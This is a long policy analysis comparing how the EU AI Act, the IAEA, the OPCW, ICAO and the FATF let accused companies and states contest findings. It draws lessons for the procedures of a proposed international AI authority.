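The EU's AI Act gives the Commission three main powers over general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Article 91 lets it ask developers for documents and information. Article 92 lets it test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is not enough or if it needs to investigate large-scale risks. Article 93 lets it request that the developer take measures, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

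These powers apply to the European market, so the Commission can keep a model out of the EU, but the Act gives it no clear power to halt a training run in Texas, which a treaty body might be able to do. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties. The developer may submit evidence that its model is an exception. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains no such exception for runs above its limit.

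Article 94 applies the hearing rules in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's law on checking the safety of products. An order must state its exact grounds and tell the company how to challenge it. The Commission must give the company at least ten working days to comment before issuing an order, unless health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects makes the matter too urgent. In that case, the Commission must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and then promptly review the order.

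The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds detailed rules for tests and fines. The Commission can demand the model's source code and weights, and can have the developer switch off the logs that would show what the testers did. Those logs would help the developer check the test for errors, and the rules do not guarantee it a separate record. The developer may object that an appointed expert is not independent.

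Before the Commission fines a developer, it sends preliminary findings and gives the developer at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The developer may see the documents that the findings mention, with secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see nearly the whole file if they promise not to reveal it, which extends the cleared-lawyer solution to other experts. Internal papers of the Commission and its scientific panel remain closed unless the Commission needs them to prove an infringement. Unlike the competition rules, these rules do not provide for an oral hearing or a Hearing Officer.

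| | Competition fine | AI Act fine | AI Act request to restrict or withdraw a model | AI Act interim measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reply beforehand | At least four weeks | At least 21 days | At least ten working days, unless urgent | Probably none |
| Oral hearing | On request | Not in the rules | Not in the rules | Not in the rules |
| Access to the file | Yes | Yes, after preliminary findings | Not in the rules | Not in the rules |
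| Court review | Legality and facts; full power over the amount | Legality and facts; full power over the amount | Legality and facts | Legality and facts |

The most disputed provision, Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, lets the Commission order interim measures against a developer, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens any proceedings. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Unlike the competition rules, the article does not require the damage to be irreparable or the order to have an end date.

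CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected to the draft. It argued that the AI Act allows such orders only against AI systems, meaning finished products, and not against the models inside them. It also argued that the Commission cannot give itself new powers in an implementing regulation, and that the article did not give developers a right to be heard. The Commission kept the power in the final text.

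The argument about powers is stronger. Article 93 covers withdrawing models, but it refers to requests, and the two articles on which the Commission based its regulation concern tests and fines. A developer could raise this argument before the General Court if the Commission ever used the power.

The argument about hearings is legally weaker, because the AI Act ranks above the implementing regulation and Article 94 should apply anyway. But an interim order is urgent by definition, so it would usually fall under the urgency exception, and the developer could respond only afterwards. Even then, the developer might know little, because the right to see the file begins with the preliminary findings, which come later, if at all. The Commission could therefore bar a model from the EU, and the developer would have a right to reply but no right under these rules to see the test results.

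The EU courts can rewrite a fine, but they could only annul an order restricting a company, as in *Kadi*, and not replace it with a milder one. They also rarely suspend a measure while a case is pending because of financial losses, however large, since a company can usually recover money later.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models, which include fines and corrective measures, took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission sent developers its first requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

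Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers that the Commission has not named, reportedly including some of the most advanced, and asked about security, outside testing and how they monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for misleading answers. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and describes the replies as being about safety and security. It adds that a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

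On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or barred a model, so nobody yet knows how it will use the urgency exception. If the Commission had issued the order that Anthropic received from Washington in June, it would have had to state the exact grounds, and Anthropic could have challenged the order in the General Court.

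### What another authority could not copy

An AI authority could adopt much of this procedure in its own rules. It could limit its final decision to the accusations in its notice, let a developer's outside engineers read the file, and appoint a hearing officer.

The EU's court would be much harder for an international AI authority to copy. The EU's 27 member states have accepted, by treaty, a court that hears a company's case without any government's permission. The General Court has 54 judges, two from each country, which is more than an authority with a few cases a year could justify. The same treaties let companies claim damages from the EU, whereas an international organisation can normally plead immunity. When the Commission fines a company, national authorities have to enforce the fine after checking only that the document is genuine. If a member state refuses to follow a judgment,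 the Court of Justice can fine the state.

Governments accept all this partly because they want to trade in a single market, and foreign companies accept it because they want to sell there. An AI treaty could offer access to chips as a similar benefit, but the United States and China would be as wary of judges who could overrule them as of a council that could outvote them. The commissioners must also act independently of their home governments, whereas the executive council in the draft by Scher and colleagues consists of governments.

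A smaller group of states might manage more. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein belong to the European market but not to the EU. They have their own surveillance authority and court, and apply essentially the same competition rules as the EU. They could do this because the rules already existed and the three governments trusted them. States that disagreed about which AI models are dangerous would start without existing rules or that trust.

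Even if an international AI authority had a hearing officer, the officer would have less influence without a court to hear appeals. In Brussels, a department that ignores the officer's warning about a withheld document risks both a critical report and losing the whole case on appeal.

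## How do states contest findings by nuclear, chemical weapons and aviation bodies?

If a government refused to carry out a stop order, the AI authority would have to make a noncompliance finding against it. Three international bodies already make such findings against states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the ban on chemical weapons, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets rules for air travel and decides disputes about them. Governments vote on the findings in all three. A state that loses at ICAO can appeal to the International Court of Justice, but a state that loses at the IAEA or OPCW mostly has to win over other governments.

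### How a nuclear finding reaches the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report noncompliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. If the Board finds that a state broke its obligations, it calls on the state to correct the breach at once and reports the breach to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does nothing, the Board can cut off the Agency's technical help, and the members can suspend the state's membership rights. Binding sanctions require a Security Council decision.

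Most countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections by signing a version of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153). Under paragraph 19, the IAEA's Board may report a state if the Agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone into weapons. The Board doesn't have to prove that the state built anything, so a government can be reported for locking out inspectors. Before it acts, the Board must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. The state may also ask the Board to consider any question about the agreement and may take part in the discussion.

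Paragraph 22 provides for binding arbitration. In East Germany's agreement, which Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972) reprinted, the government and the Agency each name one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. But the arbitrators can't hear a dispute about a finding under paragraph 19 or about anything the Board does as a result. Iran's agreement has the same exclusion.

Arbitration is therefore available only for the smaller disputes. For example, Iran and the Agency disagree about whether Iran could stop applying a rule requiring it to supply the design of a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. Arbitrators could settle this question, although neither side appears to have asked them to.

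The exclusion keeps a state from using a long arbitration to move material that inspectors had lost track of, but paragraph 18 already deals with this danger. If the Board decides that an action is essential and urgent, the state must take it without delay, even if arbitration has begun. The drafters could therefore have let arbitrators review findings without giving the accused state any extra time, and an AI treaty could do this.

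### Iran's two findings

In November 2003 the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that Iran had hidden a uranium enrichment programme for 18 years and had imported uranium without declaring it. The IAEA Board deplored this but did not find Iran in noncompliance while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Tehran, which had voluntarily suspended enrichment. In August 2005 Iran restarted uranium conversion, a step that precedes enrichment. The next month the Board found that the failures described in the 2003 report constituted noncompliance.

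Iran objected that it had already corrected the breaches, that no inspector had formally reported noncompliance, and that the IAEA Board was punishing it for ending a voluntary suspension. The last objection was the strongest, because the Board had known the facts for nearly two years and acted when the diplomacy changed. But the breaches were real, and the delay had worked in Iran's favour. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. A 2015 deal lifted them. Britain, France and Germany used the deal's procedure to restore them in September 2025, a step Russia and China consider invalid.

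The second finding came on 12 June 2025. In IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board found Iran noncompliant because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran then suspended cooperation with the Agency.

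| Date | Board's decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Finds noncompliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Finds noncompliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 June 2026 | Demands information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

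Article XII.C requires the Board to report noncompliance but sets no deadline, and the Board took about four months the first time and 15 months the second. In June 2026 the Board was still offering "to address the timing and content" of the report, according to IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The finding therefore remained a bargaining tool, which may have been useful to negotiators but left Iran with no deadline for a decision.

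Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said in response to the September referral that Iran had not been noncompliant and that the problem stemmed from the American and Israeli attacks (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)). The attacks can't be a defence to the original finding, which concerns uranium traces that inspectors had investigated for years before the war (The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). They are a stronger defence to the complaint that Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, and the Agency has acknowledged that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. But the safeguards agreement has no clause that lets a state suspend inspections because another country attacked it.

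Iran also calls the Board's decisions political, and the rules give it some grounds for that complaint. The United States, which had bombed the sites and was again at war with Iran in September 2026, proposed the referral with the three European governments and voted for it. Nothing in the Statute required it to abstain. Iran's allies, just as predictably, voted against the referral. Hindustan Times' *UN nuclear watchdog board 'reports' Iran to the UN Security Council*, which carried the AP's account, adds that one member could not vote because it was behind on its dues. The Agency therefore excludes governments from votes for unpaid dues, but not for having a stake in the case.

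By late November 2026 the referral had produced little. Russia and China can veto new sanctions. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other site. The Director General proposed that Iran let them back gradually. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Resolutions can also reduce the Agency's access. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport 2025) reports that a November 2025 resolution prompted Iran to cancel an agreement on how inspections would resume.

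### Why not South Korea and Egypt?

The best evidence that the Board treats states unequally is its handling of South Korea and Egypt. In 2004 South Korea told the Agency that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000, some of it to 77 per cent, and had separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s. It had declared neither experiment at the time. In early 2005 the Agency reported that Egypt had also failed to declare nuclear material and experiments. In both cases the Board discussed the matter and its chair summed up the members' concern, but no one called a vote on noncompliance and the Board made no such finding.

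In South Korea's case, the Board replied that the quantities were small, the government had cooperated, and nothing suggested that the experiments had continued. Iran's programme was far larger, and Iran had hidden it for much longer. These are good reasons for a milder response to South Korea, but they don't explain why the Board didn't find a breach, because the duty to declare doesn't depend on a government's good intentions.

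The Board could also record a breach without seeking punishment. Libya gave up a secret weapons programme in December 2003, and the following March the Board found it noncompliant, commended its cooperation, and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only". Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the Agency's inspections until 2005, has argued that the Board should have found South Korea and Egypt noncompliant as well. On this view, Iran was right that the Board was inconsistent, but the Board should have been stricter with the other two.

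Neither the IAEA Statute nor the standard safeguards agreement defines noncompliance, which makes it hard to challenge differences in how similar cases are treated. Drafters of an AI treaty could separate the finding from its consequences. The authority would have to find noncompliance whenever a state let a developer exceed the compute threshold without approval. The size of the excess, the state's cooperation and any self-reporting would affect only the consequences. If an American and a Chinese laboratory each exceeded the threshold by 2 per cent, both cases would at least lead to the same finding.

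### Chemical weapons: questions first, then inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets any member ask another to explain a suspicious activity. The other state has ten days to reply. If the first state is not satisfied with the answer, it can ask the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council to obtain a better one, and the Director-General can call in experts.

A member can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council blocks it within 12 hours by a vote of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 votes. The Council may block only a request that is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision.

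The accused state can't refuse the inspectors, but it may negotiate how much they see and cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. It has up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them inside the site's perimeter. Both the accused state and its accuser may take part in the Council's review of the inspection report, which also considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. The AI treaty draft by Scher and colleagues borrows other parts of this procedure but reverses the default by requiring its Council's consensus for an inspection.

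No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection. If inspectors found nothing, the government that requested the inspection would be embarrassed and its rival cleared. The 108 hours may also be long enough to move a small laboratory. A data centre with thousands of chips would be much harder to move, but operators could wipe its logs in minutes, so an AI authority would need to secure the records first.

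If a state fails to fix a problem by the deadline set by the OPCW's Executive Council, Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the Conference of all member states restrict or suspend the state's rights on the Council's recommendation. In especially grave cases, the Conference refers the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Under Article XIV, a dispute can go to the International Court of Justice only if the states in the dispute agree. An accused state can't bring the OPCW before the Court or force its accuser to appear.

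### How Syria lost its vote and got it back

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,000 people and the United States threatened air strikes. Chemical attacks continued. A joint team of the UN and the OPCW identified culprits until late 2017, when Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate in the Security Council. In June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify culprits itself, and the OPCW set up an Investigation and Identification Team.

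In April 2020, the first report by the Investigation and Identification Team of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In July, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the places where it had made and stored them. Syria did not comply. In April 2021, shortly after a second report blamed the air force for a chlorine attack on Saraqib, the Conference of the States Parties suspended Syria's right to vote, to sit on the Council and to hold office. The vote was 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, and Syria was allowed to vote. No member had received this penalty before.

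Syria therefore had notice, a deadline and a chance to put things right, but it could not challenge the team's conclusions in court. Russia and Syria argued that the Convention gives the OPCW no power to assign blame and that this power belongs to the Security Council. They also attacked the evidence, because the team had not visited the sites and had relied on material that others collected.

The argument that the organisation had no power to assign blame was serious but probably wrong. The Conference has a general duty to promote the Convention's purpose, and the Convention's rules on investigating alleged attacks require inspectors to report any information that could identify where the weapons came from. Leaving blame to the Security Council would also have given Russia, Syria's main ally, a veto. Syria's complaint that the team worked from a distance is weak because, as the organisation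 replied, Syria had refused to let the team into the country. The team did not blame only the government, and in 2024 it attributed a mustard gas attack on Marea to Islamic State.

Members could have asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on the team's powers, but they never did.

The sharpest factual dispute concerned Douma, a suburb of Damascus where dozens of people died on 7 April 2018. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets a week later, before inspectors reached the site. In March 2019 an OPCW mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. Leaked documents then showed that an OPCW engineer thought the two gas cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air. Another inspector had complained that managers altered a draft of an earlier report. Russia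 and Syria took this as proof that rebels had staged the attack.

The Director-General, Fernando Arias, ordered an inquiry, which concluded in February 2020 that the two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. He said that neither had seen all the evidence and that he stood by the report. But the inquiry did not settle the inspectors' objection, because they could have breached confidentiality and still been right about the cylinders. The attribution team gave a better answer in January 2023, when it reported that it had tested several explanations, including a staged attack, and found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders.

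The organisation could have avoided the harm caused by this delay of almost four years by publishing the engineer's assessment in 2019 with its reasons for rejecting it. Evaluators of AI models will disagree at least as often, and if an AI authority hides a dissenting test result, the result may leak during the vote.

After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government invited OPCW inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 sites to the OPCW, but about 100 more may exist, according to i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets that Assad's government had not declared, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The find confirms that Syria's declarations were false, but it cannot show who attacked Douma.

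On 9 July 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights, ending a penalty that had lasted just over five years. *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026) reports that the decision was made by consensus. Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) called the penalty largely symbolic. It ended because Syria had a new government, and the loss of its vote in The Hague had done little to bring that about.

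### Aviation: an appeal to judges

Under Article 84 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, which created ICAO, a state that can't settle a disagreement by negotiation may bring it to ICAO's Council of 36 member governments. ICAO has no inspectors for disputes between states. Each side submits written pleadings, as in a court case, and Council members may not vote on disputes to which they are a party. When Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain brought a case over the Ukrainian airliner that Iran shot down in 2020, the Council gave Iran twelve weeks to file its defence and then three more, according to Iran's application published by the ICJ (2025).

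A state that loses a dispute before the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has 60 days to appeal to an arbitral tribunal or the International Court of Justice, and the ruling of either is final. Under Article 86 of the Chicago Convention, an appeal normally suspends the Council's decision, but a finding that an airline is breaking the Convention stays in force during the appeal unless the Council decides otherwise. States that defy a final decision can lose their votes in ICAO.

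The International Court of Justice first heard an appeal from the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in 1972, in a case between India and Pakistan. The second arose from the blockade of Qatar. In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and Qatar complained to the ICAO Council. The four states replied that the real dispute was over Qatar's alleged support for terrorism, which an aviation body had no authority to judge, and that Qatar had not tried to negotiate. The Council rejected these objections in a secret ballot in June 2018 without giving reasons, and the four states appealed.

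In July 2020 the ICJ ruled for Qatar, holding that the ICAO Council keeps jurisdiction over a disagreement about aviation rules even when it is part of a wider political dispute (*Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020*, 2020). A similar rule would help an AI authority, since an accused state could almost always say that a dispute over chips was really about trade or Taiwan.

The four states had also complained of a "manifest violation" of due process, including the Council's failure to give reasons. The Court held that the Council's procedure had not fundamentally prejudiced a just outcome, and that the Court could decide the legal questions correctly for itself. That reasoning suits jurisdiction, which is a question of law, but it would be less suitable for a finding of fact, where judges need to know which evidence the Council believed. The Court did advise the Council to give reasons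 in future. Qatar's case never reached a ruling on the merits, because its neighbours ended the blockade in January 2021.

One of the judges, Kirill Gevorgian of Russia, doubted that the Council was suited to judging at all, noting that it consists of states, "each of which is likely to have its own political agenda" (Gevorgian, 2020).

### Flight MH17

Russia now makes the same objection in its own case, which concerns Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. A missile destroyed the aircraft over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the ICAO Council in March 2022. On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that their claims were well founded in fact and law, its first decision on the merits of a dispute between members (ICAO, 2025). The Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025) reports that a large majority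 supported the finding and that the two countries then asked the Council to order Russia to negotiate over reparations. The Council issued its written decision on 30 June.

Australia had a seat on the Council but could not vote because it was a party to the case. Malaysia, whose airline operated the flight, also had a seat and was allowed to vote because it was not a party. Russia had lost its seat in 2022.

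Russia appealed on 18 September 2025. According to Pezzano (2026), in *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, its main argument is that the Convention leaves states free to act in wartime, so the Council had no jurisdiction over a missile fired in an armed conflict. The Council had reasoned that the wartime clause protects only force that complies with the UN Charter or the laws of war. Pezzano goes further and argues that no aggressor may benefit from the clause, but he concedes that this would be difficult to apply here because no authoritative body had determined that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

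Russia also disputes the facts. The American Society of International Law lists the standard of proof, the handling of evidence and the attribution of the attack to Russia among Russia's grounds. According to TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman complained that the Council members were not independent judges and had adopted hostile countries' findings without investigating. The criticism of the procedure is partly fair, because the Council had no investigators and the Dutch-led criminal investigation included Ukraine, which had an obvious interest in the result.

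Russia's conduct weakens the complaint. It vetoed an international tribunal for MH17 in 2015, and by walking out of the Council's proceedings in 2024 it gave up the chance to test the evidence there. Courts have also reached similar conclusions. A Dutch court convicted three men in 2022, and the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible in July 2025.

Russia filed its full written argument against the ICAO Council's MH17 decision at the UN's International Court of Justice on 29 June 2026. The Netherlands and Australia will reply next, followed by oral hearings, a Russian official told RIA Novosti (*Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17*, 2026). In November the foreign ministry was still promising to show that the investigators were biased (Prime, *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17*, 2026). The Qatar appeal took two years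 on jurisdiction alone, so a ruling may take years. Until then, Article 86 of the Chicago Convention suspends the decision, and Russia does not have to negotiate.

The International Court of Justice has decided only two appeals from the ICAO Council, both about jurisdiction, so it is unclear how closely the judges will examine the facts in Russia's appeal over Flight MH17. If they defer to the Council on who fired the missile, the appeal will be close to a review of legality alone. If they weigh the evidence again, Russia will get the independent hearing it says the Council denied it.

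### Three ways to judge a state

| | IAEA | OPCW | ICAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the facts | The Agency's inspectors | The organisation's inspectors and, for Syria, its attribution team | The Council, from evidence the parties submit |
| Who votes | Board of 35 governments | Council of 41 governments; all members on suspending rights | Council of 36 governments |
| May the accused vote? | Yes, if it has a seat | Yes, except on blocking a challenge inspection | No, and neither may the accuser |
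| Can a court review the finding? | No; arbitration covers only other disputes | Only if the states in dispute agree to go to court | Yes, the International Court of Justice |
| During a challenge | The finding stands | The finding stands | An appeal normally suspends the decision |

The IAEA and the OPCW are better at finding facts than ICAO, which is better at judging them. An AI authority could combine these strengths by having its own inspectors establish how much computation a run used, barring the accuser and the accused from voting, and allowing an appeal. That voting rule would not work on the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose.

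The aviation appeal is the most useful precedent for an AI treaty because the United States, China and Russia all belong to the Chicago Convention, and so have accepted that the International Court of Justice can overrule a technical body in disputes that involve them. They may be less willing to accept this for AI, because the Convention has a wartime exception and for decades few Article 84 cases could have gone against a great power. The appeal would also do little for a developer directly, since only states can appear before the Court and a ruling two years after a stop order would come too late to save a model. A ruling could still correct the counting rule or treaty interpretation that led to the finding, and every later order would have to follow it.

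## How does the Financial Action Task Force list states, and why is its procedure criticised?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no treaty, unlike the nuclear, chemical weapons and aviation bodies, which make findings against states that signed theirs. The G7 governments created it in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money, and its mandate is not intended to create legal rights or obligations. Its 40 members are 38 countries and territories, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council.

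The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards, the FATF Recommendations, that call on governments to make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments, among much else. The standards are not formally binding, yet more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow them, largely because the Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Foreign banks then ask customers in listed countries more questions or stop dealing with them.

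### The first list, 2000 to 2006

In June 2000 the Task Force named 15 "non-cooperative countries and territories", among them Israel, Liechtenstein, the Philippines and Russia. It added eight more the next year. It reviewed only non-members, using 25 criteria written for the purpose, while its members evaluated one another under the ordinary Recommendations and were not subject to listing.

Listed governments passed new laws. Russia left the list in 2002 and joined the Task Force a year later. Ukraine left in February 2004, according to the Ukrainian financial site Минфин's *FATF исключила Монако и еще три страны из серого списка* (2026). Myanmar was the last to leave, in October 2006.

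But the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, whose help the Task Force needed, objected to this method. Nearly every country belongs to the two institutions, and they would assess countries against the Recommendations only if the process was uniform, voluntary and cooperative. In 2002 the Task Force agreed to stop reviewing new countries for the list while the two institutions tried out such assessments. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the G20 governments asked for public lists again. The lists that began in 2010 use the same evaluation for members and non-members.

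### From an evaluation to a listing

A listing normally starts with a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other governments examine a country's laws and practice. They grade the laws against 40 Recommendations and the results against 11 outcomes, such as whether investigators confiscate criminal money.

The procedures in FATF (2024) fix the rules in advance. For a report that the plenary, the meeting of all members, will discuss in June, the experts apply the standards in force on 1 March of the previous year. However, the plenary's new interpretations of a standard apply immediately to every later report, so a country may be judged on an interpretation it could not prepare for. The country comments on the drafts and defends itself at the plenary. The Task Force then checks the report for consistency with others before publishing it.

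A country goes to the International Co-operation Review Group if its evaluation report is bad enough. The thresholds are public. In the round of evaluations that began in 2013, a country was referred if it received the lowest grade on at least six of the 11 outcomes, or either of the two lowest grades on at least 20 of the 40 Recommendations. A member or a regional body can also nominate a country because of a specific risk, without waiting for an evaluation.

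The country then has a year to fix its problems before experts report on its progress, according to FATF's *Handout 5th Round Procedures*. In October 2024 the Task Force changed how it chooses which countries go further in the process. It now gives priority to countries that meet the thresholds and are either members, high-income countries (unless they have two banks or fewer) or holders of more than $10 billion in financial assets, twice the earlier figure (FATF, 2024). It passes over least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest states, unless it agrees that one poses a significant risk, in which case that country may get two years instead of one.

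If the problems remain, a small group of experts works out an action plan with the government, which makes a high-level political commitment to carry it out. The plenary then decides by consensus whether to list the country. *Out of the grey* (Rahme, 2026) reports that Lebanon still had ten requirements to meet in November 2026. It must identify the real owners of companies, monitor cash, gold and precious stones crossing its borders, and show investigations, prosecutions and convictions for money laundering. Although a government can promise investigations, it can't promise convictions without putting pressure on its courts.

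A country leaves the grey list once it has completed its plan and experts have visited to confirm that the reforms are working. The Task Force listed Côte d'Ivoire on 25 October 2024, accepted on 19 June 2026 that it had substantially completed its plan, and removed it on 30 October after a visit, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

### The two lists

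FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from its grey list at its October plenary and added no countries, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). The list below is from FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), issued in June, minus these four.

| | Grey list | Black list |
|---|---|---|
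| Official name | Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring | High-Risk Jurisdictions Subject to a Call for Action |
| Position of the state | Has committed to an action plan | Has serious failings that it has not fixed |
| What other countries should do | Take the listing into account when they assess risk | Apply extra checks; against Iran and North Korea, also countermeasures, such as refusing to let their banks open branches |
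| On the list since 30 October 2026 | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea |

The plenary also gave two countries until February 2027 to improve. If Myanmar makes no further progress by then, the Task Force will consider countermeasures. If Vietnam does not show tangible improvement, the Task Force will consider "next steps", which it has not specified.

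Governments turn these lists into law. British regulations used to require banks to run extra checks on business with countries on either list. Since 30 June 2026 they have required them only for countries on the black list, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). The regulations refer to whatever the Task Force publishes after each plenary, so its decisions change British banks' duties without a vote in Parliament.

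### What a listing costs

The best-known estimate of grey-listing's effect on capital flows comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 IMF working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold. Using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, they estimated that grey-listing cut capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average, including a fall of about 3 per cent of GDP in foreign direct investment. To separate the effect of listing from other influences on capital flows, they used a machine-learning method to select the relevant control variables from a large set of candidates.

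That is a very large effect, since many emerging economies receive less foreign capital than that in an ordinary year. The estimate's main weakness is that the Task Force does not list countries at random. A government in political or financial trouble is more likely both to fail an evaluation and to lose investors, and the control variables may not fully account for this. The figure is also an average over very different economies, and the data end before the Task Force listed Pakistan in 2018 and South Africa in 2023.

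Other studies found smaller effects. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) examined records of payments between banks and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. These results cover the number of payments, not their value. Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro (2017) found no robust evidence that listing reduced capital flows. The cost of listing is therefore probably real, but it may be well below the IMF paper's figure and likely depends on how much a country relies on foreign banks.

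Governments act as if listing harms them. The political scientist Julia Morse found in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) that listed states criminalised terrorist financing faster than others, and she attributes much of the pressure to banks. Passing a law is easier than enforcing it, though, and some countries are later listed again. Nigeria has left a list three times since 2000, most recently in October 2025, when the Task Force also removed South Africa, Mozambique and Burkina Faso (Digital Policy Alert, *FATF released updated list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring*, 2025).

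### Nobody outside the plenary can correct it

A state that thinks the plenary got its case wrong cannot appeal to a court or independent panel. The members that evaluate the state also run the consistency check, negotiate the plan and make the decision. The FATF is not based on a treaty, so it has no clause sending disputes to the International Court of Justice like the one in the aviation convention.

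Defenders of the system answer that a listed state gets far more warning than most targets of UN sanctions. It knows the grading rules, comments on the findings, has at least a year to improve and negotiates the plan by which the Task Force will judge it. These steps protect a state from surprise and probably catch many factual errors. They do less for a state that objects to how the evaluators weighed the facts, because it must persuade the same governments. The state also agrees to the plan under pressure, much as an athlete consents to sports arbitration, because refusing to commit risks the black list.

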